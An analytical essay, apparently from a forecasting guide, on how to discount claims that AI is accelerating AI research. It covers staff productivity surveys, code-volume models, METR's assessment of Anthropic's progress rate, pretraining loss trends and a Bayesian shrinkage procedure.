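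Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, and the surveys aren't directly comparable. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 people estimated productivity gains of between 30% and 700%. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times as productive. With only 16 responses, a single answer of 700% raises the mean a lot, so the typical respondent probably gave a figure below it.

In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The poll produced the 4-fold figure that Redwood Research found hard to interpret in April. Anthropic later explained that 4 was the median answer, and that respondents were comparing their output with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If respondents followed that wording, they left out projects like the website, and the figure needs a smaller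 correction than an ordinary speed estimate. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were instead thinking of the tasks they now do with AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4-fold.

The rise from 2.5 to 4 in these two surveys is weak evidence of a trend, because one figure is a mean from 16 people and the other a median from 130. Later surveys may produce much higher figures without a matching gain in research. In the website example, if AI becomes 100 times as fast as a person at building websites, the same four hours replace 400 hours of manual work, and the speed figure rises from 3.9 to 10.9. If the larger website is still worth only eight hours of ordinary work, the gain in value stays at 1.1.

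Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that AI was not automating research. Its February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6, and concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

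METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, because by then it had other evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Its criticism of the survey is useful to forecasters because not all the faults it found exaggerate AI's effect. When a survey is badly designed, a forecaster should widen the range of plausible values, but lower the central estimate only if the faults tend to inflate the answers.

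METR's November assessment of Anthropic also used surveys, along with about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't apply the same checks to it.

### From lines of code to labour uplift

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory or imagination. Code per person at Anthropic rose 8-fold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the true gain.

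Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else that researchers do:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

In this Cobb-Douglas function, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^β. If researchers spent half their time coding, an 8-fold increase in code gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

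Kwa found that the uplift depends surprisingly little on the formula's assumption that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, which may be wrong. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would move much of their time out of coding, so they could have produced 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding about 23 times faster. The time this frees for other work gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on coding, so making it 4.2 times faster would be enough to produce that much code, and the uplift would be 3.07.

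The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers spent coding. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and said a fuller analysis should vary it. The formula would give 1.87 at 30% and 4.29 at 70%.

Kwa first corrects for wordiness, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, ten of the developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa took 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the 8-fold increase to 8/1.83, or about 4.4-fold. The square root of that gives an uplift of 2.09. A different calculation from the same trial gives 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, and using 1.47 instead of 1.83 raises the uplift to 2.33.

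The second correction is for uneven gains. AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than writing the code that runs an expensive experiment, but a line count weights both equally. Kwa assumed that high-stakes code gets a third of the speedup on a log scale. If low-stakes code is written 22.6 times faster, high-stakes code is written 2.8 times faster. This correction alone gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how much coding time went to low-stakes work before AI. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

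Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a whole statistical analysis as a single sanity check. People wouldn't do these things by hand, but with AI they take little effort. Kwa's model partly accounts for this by valuing each additional line less than the one before. It also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits research, but Kwa concedes that they may write extra code because it has become more fun.

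Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions, and modest changes to the assumptions bring the uplift well below 2. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that is worthless, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6.

Kwa nevertheless thinks the uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. One reason is that code per person kept rising after AI was already writing most of the code. It was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, by which point AI wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't rule out a growing amount of low-value code.

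The other main reason is that the calculation counts only AI's effect on code. If AI also increases other work by a factor of 1.3, the uncorrected estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22, and the one corrected only for wordiness rises from 2.09 to about 2.4. AI seems very likely to contribute something to reading, planning and analysing results, so the range of 1.84 to 2.08 is probably too low in this respect. Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether this outweighs the effect of the low-value code, so that remains a matter of judgment.

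Changes in hiring could also explain part of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and a more experienced workforce might write more code with or without AI. But when they followed individual employees over time, they found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so hiring can't explain the whole increase.

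### Code that doesn't become finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used records of when each developer had used AI tools to compare those who used them with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

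The gains shrank at each step toward a finished product. LeadDev reports that the most autonomous agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by 65% and software releases by 20%. MIT Sloan puts the increase in releases at 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total usage.

A 741% increase is 8.4-fold, close to Anthropic's 8-fold increase. On a log scale, releases rose only 9% to 12% as much as lines of code. The same share of Anthropic's increase, also on a log scale, would be a 1.2- to 1.3-fold gain.

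That is too low to use as an estimate for a lab. Releases are a crude measure of output because one can contain much more work than another. Research code also rarely needs a release. A researcher who writes a script to test an idea can use the result the same day, without preparing the script for the public or persuading anyone to install it. The finding about app usage is even less relevant, since people have limited time to use apps, however many there are.

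Demirer and colleagues' explanation does apply to labs. People still have to do some of the steps between writing code and finishing a product, and those steps limit the total. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Six hours of agent work per employee hour therefore doesn't imply a 6-fold or 7-fold labour uplift.

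Demirer and colleagues also estimate how easily AI can replace human effort in producing software. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 means that neither can replace the other and 1 corresponds to Kwa's simple formula. Kwa rejects values that low for coding and other research work, because at 0.3 coding would have to be about 114 times faster and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it.

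The two elasticities describe different things, so both could be right. But Kwa's argument depends on researchers not wasting time on code. If they do, the 8-fold increase is compatible with a much lower elasticity and a smaller uplift. A time-use survey that recorded how much of the week Anthropic's researchers spend on code, and on which code, would help more than another estimate of how many lines they write.

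### Matching the correction to the measure

The gap between felt and measured effects in the 2025 trial could be used to correct later self-reports in several ways, which give very different answers. One such self-report, Anthropic's 4-fold figure from March 2026, corresponds to 75% less time for the same work.

- The developers were wrong by 39 percentage points. Subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 36%, a speedup of 1.6.
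- They overestimated the speedup by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or 1.49. Dividing 4 by that gives 2.7.
- Their retained share was ln 0.84 / ln 1.25, or −78%. Applying it gives 0.34, which would mean that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers three times slower.

The last answer is absurd, and we can't tell from the trial which of the other two is better. The trial also produced just one result, from 16 people. METR knows of no other study that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

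The tools and their users have changed as well. Only 44% of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before, and the models they used were more than a year old by the time of Anthropic's poll. For the returning developers in the second experiment, AI's estimated effect went from adding 19% to task time to cutting it by 18%, despite a selection effect that probably hid some of the gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The 2025 trial still shows that people can misjudge AI's effect even after weeks of using it, so self-reports need a discount, but it doesn't show how large that discount should be.

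| Measure | Likely error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported speed | Includes work that people would not have done by hand; people misjudge their gains | Downward, using answers about value if there are any |
| Self-reported value | People misjudge their gains | Downward by an uncertain amount |
| Lines of code | Wordier and less useful code; coding is only part of the job | Divide by wordiness, then raise to the power of coding's share of time; add any gain in other work |
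| Share of code written by AI | No baseline | Don't convert it to a speedup |
| Software releases | Misses unreleased work and differences in size | Use as a check on code counts, not as a measure of research |
| Time on tasks that developers chose to submit | People hold back the tasks where AI helps most | Upward, unless those tasks have little value |

METR's survey gives a rough way to convert speed into value. Its respondents reported a median speed gain of 3-fold and median value gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which are 31% to 63% as large on a log scale. Applying those shares to Anthropic's 4-fold figure gives a labour uplift of 1.5- to 2.4-fold. The correction may be too large if Anthropic's staff did leave out work they wouldn't otherwise have done, and too small if they also overestimated their gains on the rest.

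Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 are close to the two ends of that range. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both knew about Anthropic's survey and Kwa's figure is for a slightly later period. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, a forecaster could reasonably use a labour uplift of 1.5 to 2.5, but would still have to convert it into a progress speedup. Other labs need their own estimates, and Anthropic will need a new one after its next few models.

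## Correcting claims that a lab's overall progress has sped up

Instead of converting a labour uplift into a progress speedup, a forecaster can check whether the lab's models now improve faster than they used to. The baseline is then the lab's own past rate of progress, and the forecaster has to choose which months count as the past, which models to include and which score to follow. Those choices can change the estimated speedup as much as tuning AdamW changed the optimizer results.

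### Fitting a trend that bends

The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In its usual form, a model with capability C that takes a benchmark of difficulty D has

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

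where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fitting this formula to many results at once puts all the models on one scale, even if they took different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link it to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

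To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint T:

score(t) = s + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The score rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year afterwards, so the speedup is (b + c)/b. AECI rises about 29 points a year on Anthropic's recent trend. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year.

This method can mistake a one-off jump for lasting acceleration. Suppose a lab's scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, apart from a single 8-point jump when it starts training a larger class of model half a year after the breakpoint. Two lines that meet can't reproduce a jump, so the fit spreads the 8 points over the period after the breakpoint. If the lab's models are spread evenly over the year after the breakpoint and the earlier slope stays fixed, the best-fitting later slope is 24 points a year, an apparent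 1.6-fold speedup even though the underlying pace never changed. A forecaster who extended the line would expect a gain of 24 points in the next year, but the lab would gain 15.

More data would eventually reveal the error. With a second year of models, the same fit would give a speedup of about 1.4, and the figure would keep falling as more models were added. The analyst can also add a separate term for the jump, so that the fit estimates how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the slope. But a lab releases only a handful of leading models a year, which is often too few to separate the two.

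### What METR measured at Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR had much better data than outsiders usually get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The information Anthropic shared included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's scores, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use the unreleased models.

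Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

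Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, which is probably a fair reading of METR's view. But private evidence shouldn't make a forecaster much more certain if the people who have seen it can interpret it in several ways. It seems reasonable to treat METR's central judgement as that of a well-informed expert, and to base the width of the forecast range on data that other people can examine.

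*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's central judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, but they called it highly uncertain and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

The AECI estimate is a speedup of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in the year to October 2026. The interval covers only the random error within one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable choices. An analyst who had published only the 1.1 version would have concluded from the same models that progress had hardly accelerated. The extremes are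 less plausible than the middle, but a forecaster who treats 1.5 to 2.8 as the full uncertainty leaves out the part that comes from the choice of baseline.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration comes from measurement error and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores exaggerate how far ahead they used to be, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. No public evidence settles which explanation is correct. But a forecaster who wants to know how fast the whole industry's best models improve should prefer 1.4 even if 1.9 is right for Anthropic.

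Accounts of the finding use different baseline periods. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, while Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. Both match METR's comparison only if progress was steady throughout the baseline period. Anthropic's safety policy sets a stricter standard. As Cotra summarises it, the company will have "dramatically accelerated" progress when its pace is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. If Anthropic's best sustained stretch before AI had been 18 points a year (an invented figure), today's 29 points would be a speedup of 1.6 by that standard.

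Cotra nevertheless concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The threshold gives Anthropic a reason to report a low figure, whereas the usual worry is that companies exaggerate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, whose public version put its research speedup below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

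"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible but misleading, because a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. When a lab reports only which side of a threshold it is on, a forecaster should assume that the figure may lie close to the threshold, which here would have meant correcting such an estimate upward. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

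Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These expectations make it less likely that METR chose its main analysis to get a high number.

### A jump, a change of slope, or both

An obvious candidate for a one-off jump in Anthropic's data is Mythos, a class of model the company introduced in 2026 above Opus, previously its most capable. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capability jumped at Mythos but progressed at the same rate before and after. The unreleased models that METR added make that argument harder to defend, because they show capability still rising quickly after the jump. Including them also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

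The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but they are compatible with a jump plus a smaller change of slope. To test this, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Another version started the faster slope ten weeks after the first internal Mythos model, to allow researchers time to learn to use it, and the ratio was 1.69.

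| Analysis of Anthropic's progress | Speedup | Share of the 1.9 estimate, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main AECI fit | 1.9 | 100% |
| Earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | About 1.7 | 83% |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a delayed change of slope | 1.69 | 82% |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and an immediate change of slope | 1.63 | 76% |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 | 52% |
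| METR, lowest alternative | 1.1 | 15% |
| METR, highest alternative | 2.9 | 166% |

Such a jump would therefore remove about a fifth to a quarter of the gain, a much smaller correction than most of the optimizer claims needed. dprkay expected a jump from the start and gives no confidence intervals for these slopes, so they are weaker evidence that a jump happened than that one is compatible with the data.

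The measured rate of progress also depends on the model family. On dprkay's plot, the Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay's partial explanation is that Anthropic can now train Opus models on Mythos outputs, so part of Opus's recent progress is catching up. An analyst who followed only Opus would mistake some of that catching up for faster discovery.

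dprkay still thinks that METR is right about the present. In this account the speedup was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about 2. If so, one straight line fitted to the whole year would average a slower period with a faster one, and the final slope would be steeper than the average. dprkay also raises the possibility that the bends are just noise. Both remain open, since an index built from benchmarks has large error bars for each model.

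Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the speedup from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist raises this possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, pointing out that the best public ECI scores also started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Developers had by then begun to use reinforcement learning at large scale to train models that reason step by step. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed none of it at the time. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025, by a similar factor. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect some lab to be moving at four times the original pace, but each of the two labs has doubled its pace only once.

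If that is right, March 2024 to October 2025 is a weak baseline, because Anthropic had not yet made full use of a method its competitor already had. This would also help explain why the speedup falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since their faster progress from 2024 on raises the baseline rate. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

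The earlier episode at least shows that the pace of progress can double without AI doing the research. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar change on another measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. That length used to grow about threefold a year, but by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, which is 2.1 times as fast on a log scale. The post attributes the faster growth to scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the compute budget and its share can no longer keep rising as quickly.

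A one-off gain from reinforcement learning should keep Anthropic's slope at its new level for a while and then let it fall, whereas a gain from AI assistance should grow as the models improve, steepening the slope. As of October 2026, METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and dprkay's reading of the most recent models also suggests further acceleration. But a few unreleased models are not enough to rule out nostalgebraist's account, so a forecaster should give it substantial probability until another six months of scores are available.

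### Pretraining loss as a second measure

Benchmark indexes reflect everything a lab does to a model, including reinforcement learning, while pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its base models predict unseen code from OpenAI itself. METR then calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

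Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In the usual formula, the loss is

L = E + A · C^(−k)

where C is effective compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and k are constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part, L − E, shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less and less. For the loss to fall seven times faster than before, effective compute would have to grow more than seven times faster on a log scale. No growth in chips comes close to that, so if the formula still holds, OpenAI's pretraining methods must have improved dramatically.

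However, the multiple depends heavily on the old rate, and OpenAI's earlier pretraining may have stalled. A stall, in which a lab puts its effort elsewhere or its large runs give disappointing results, lowers the average rate. As an invented example, suppose that the loss fell by 0.16 from 2022 through 2025, all of it in the first two years, and that it now falls by 0.28 a year. Progress is now seven times faster than the four-year average of 0.04 a year, but only 3.5 times faster than the rate in the two productive years. Using the productive years as the baseline retains 64% of the claimed speedup on a log scale.

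A stall can also distort the new rate. Researchers keep finding improvements while the big training runs are on hold, and the next successful run includes several years' worth at once. The loss then falls very quickly for a time, but only because of the backlog. This is the jump problem again, and it is hard to exclude with less than a year of data since the change. A forecaster who accepts the objection should cut the seven-fold figure substantially but not conclude that nothing happened. The acceleration would disappear completely only if progress in the productive years had been seven times faster than the average, which is impossible if those years made up more than a seventh of the period.

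OpenAI's post places AI's role mostly in the future, saying that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The loss record alone doesn't show who or what found the improvements.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. If regulators used it to set limits, labs would also have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which a base model's loss does not reflect.

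Those objections concern regulation, but they also help explain why loss and ECI can indicate different rates of progress. Better reinforcement learning can raise a lab's ECI score without changing its pretraining loss, and better pretraining may lower the loss well before the lab has turned the improved base model into a better finished product. A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of ECI points. The seven-fold figure is for OpenAI and the 1.9 is for Anthropic, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless. ECI is the closer measure for forecasting overall capability, and the loss record is best used as a sign that pretraining, at least at one lab, is not limiting progress.

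### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Even if a twofold speedup in a lab's overall progress is measured perfectly, AI is not responsible for all of it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which multiply to 2. If AI accounts for only half, its factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Dividing the extra 100% linearly instead gives 1.8 and 1.5 for AI, but these factors don't multiply correctly with what is left for the other causes. In the 80% case, 1.8 times 1.2 is 2.16, not 2. The error is small here but grows with the size of the speedup. The AI Futures Project reads METR's assessment as a speedup of 1.7 due to AI, which agrees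 with the log-scale calculation.

| Overall speedup | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% | AI's share 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 2.0 | 1.74 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| 2.8 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 1.57 |

METR's public case for a share as high as 80% is thin. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. An input that kept growing at its old rate can't explain why progress sped up, because that growth is already part of the baseline. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, dprkay notes, and one called it the biggest factor, but hiring explains the acceleration only if Anthropic's research workforce grew faster than it used to. A third researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the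 current pace are also redacted.

Tadepalli identifies an input that METR's statement about training compute does not cover. Besides the large runs that produce finished models, a lab uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research labour and compute doubles progress. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and extra compute costs the same per chip as before, the lab gets the most for its money by running K times as many experiments, because otherwise its faster researchers would have to wait for chips. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 from labour and K^0.45 from compute, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other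 20% is still attributed to whatever other causes METR had in mind.

This argument is about what a sensible company would do, and it depends on the price of chips. Anthropic can get more research compute only by buying it or by taking it from training and paying customers, and both probably get more expensive as it uses more. If the cost of extra compute rises, the lab expands its experiments less and AI's share of the gain goes up. By Greenblatt's formula, labour would account for 80% of the gain if that cost rose about 2.4-fold with every doubling of research compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives Tadepalli's figure as about 2.5.

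Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. This alone would explain an 80% labour share only if research compute had grown by a factor of just K^0.31, less than a third of the best response on a log scale. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe of a company that constantly decides how to allocate its chips. The summary also quotes one of METR's interviewees as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests Anthropic had good reason to move chips to research. But nobody outside the company knows how many it moved, and a bottleneck could equally mean researchers weren't getting the compute they wanted.

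The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. In Tadepalli's model, the lab expands its research compute only because AI has made its researchers more productive. If the baseline is what Anthropic would have achieved without AI's help, the extra compute is part of AI's effect, and METR's 80% can be correct even if all of Tadepalli's numbers are too. If the baseline is the same lab with AI but with its research compute held to the old trend, the share is 44%.

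The larger share is the better guide to how progress will respond to better models as long as the supply of chips lets labs keep expanding their experiments in step with AI's help. Once chips run short, or if governments limit research compute, a policy that Tadepalli's argument supports, further gains in labour will produce less progress and the smaller share becomes more relevant. Neither share should include extra compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway, for instance because it had raised more money.

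Estimates of labour uplift provide a partial check. Working backwards from METR's finding, and allowing for uncertainty in how much of the speedup is real and due to AI, Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and compute stays on its old trend, the effect of labour is only the square root of the uplift, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs more labour to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 from the newest internal models, but self-reports tend to run high, so the agreement is weak support.

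An uplift of 10 in October is far above the range of 1.5 to 2.5 that the evidence on productivity supported for the first half of 2026. Better models could account for some of the difference, and Tadepalli's argument could account for more. Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes a labour uplift of 5.3 to 7.4 if compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 to 3 if research compute rises in proportion to the uplift. The modest productivity estimates are therefore easier to reconcile with the large speedup in progress if Anthropic did expand its experiments.

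Figures for research compute would help resolve this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and gives a snapshot of both for Anthropic. A snapshot can't show whether growth rates have changed, so to test Tadepalli's assumption, outsiders would need Anthropic's research compute for each quarter since early 2024. They could then check whether its growth sped up at about the same time as the models' improvement.

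## Turning the evidence into a discount

A forecaster who has checked a claim usually knows roughly what is wrong with it but still needs a number. One workable procedure is to subtract the error that the comparison probably contains, then move the result toward the speedup that similar claims have usually turned out to represent. This is a proposal, not an established standard, but it borrows from methods that statisticians and charity evaluators already use.

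### The calculation

Like the retained share, the calculation uses logarithms:

reported log speedup = true effect + baseline bias + noise

The true effect is the log speedup that a perfectly fair and precise comparison would find. Baseline bias is the part of the reported figure that comes from an unfair comparison, such as one against a poorly tuned baseline. Noise is random variation, for instance in seeds, machine speed or who answered a survey. Repeating the same comparison many times averages out the noise but leaves the bias unchanged.

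In the earlier example, a training method had a claimed speedup of 2, but tuning the old method made it 1.6 times as fast. Subtracting that bias gives ln 2 − ln 1.6 = 0.693 − 0.470 = 0.223, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.25.

Part of the 0.223 may still be luck, and researchers are more likely to publish lucky results than unlucky ones. The forecaster therefore needs a prior, meaning what they would have expected of such a method before seeing this result. Suppose the prior mean is 0.05, a speedup of about 1.05, because most new training methods do little against a tuned baseline. The estimate then lies somewhere between the prior mean and the corrected result:

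estimate = prior mean + w × (corrected result − prior mean)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and depends on two variances:

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

A variance measures spread and is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The prior variance measures how much true effects differ between methods. The error variance measures how far the corrected result could be from the truth, both because of noise and because the forecaster may have subtracted the wrong bias. When methods differ a lot and the test is precise, w is close to 1 and the forecaster can take the corrected result almost as it stands. The result should barely change the forecast when w is close to 0, which happens if methods are much alike and the test is rough.

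With standard deviations of 0.15 for the prior and 0.12 for the error, w is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0144), or about 0.6. Then

estimate = 0.05 + 0.6 × (0.223 − 0.05) = 0.154

which is a speedup of about 1.17. The claim of 2 has kept 22% of its gain on a log scale. The estimate has a variance of its own, equal to w times the error variance, so its standard deviation is about 0.09. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true speedup is between 1.06 and 1.28.

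The prior mean of 0.05 and the weight of 0.6 are only illustrative. Other choices change the estimate as follows:

| Prior mean | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no speedup) | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 (1.05-fold) | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 0.15 (1.16-fold) | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

The bias affects the estimate more than either of these choices. A forecaster who kept the original prior and weight but forgot to subtract the bias would get 1.55, and one who put the effect of tuning at 1.35 instead of 1.6 would get 1.29. Time spent checking how well the baseline was tuned is therefore more useful than time spent refining the prior.

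Usually nobody has tuned the old method, so the forecaster has to guess the bias from similar claims. When Wen and colleagues retested optimizers with claimed speedups of 2, the best ones fell to 1.4 on small models and 1.1 on larger ones, which implies a bias of 0.36 to 0.60. Suppose the forecaster subtracts the midpoint, 0.48. The corrected result is 0.213, almost the same as the earlier 0.223, but it deserves less weight because the correction is a guess. If that guess has a standard deviation of 0.15, the error variance rises to 0.0144 + 0.0225 = 0.0369, w falls to 0.38, and the estimate is 1.12.

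If a source gives a 95% confidence interval, the forecaster can calculate the noise by dividing the upper end by the lower end, taking the natural logarithm, and dividing the result by 3.9. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's progress gives ln(2.8/1.5) / 3.9, or 0.16. That covers only random error. About 0.25 would be more realistic, to allow for METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks.

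### Precedents in medicine and charity evaluation

Selected results tend to be too large, which statisticians call the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed how to estimate the exaggeration. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design and keeping only the statistically significant results. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of those results divided by the true effect.

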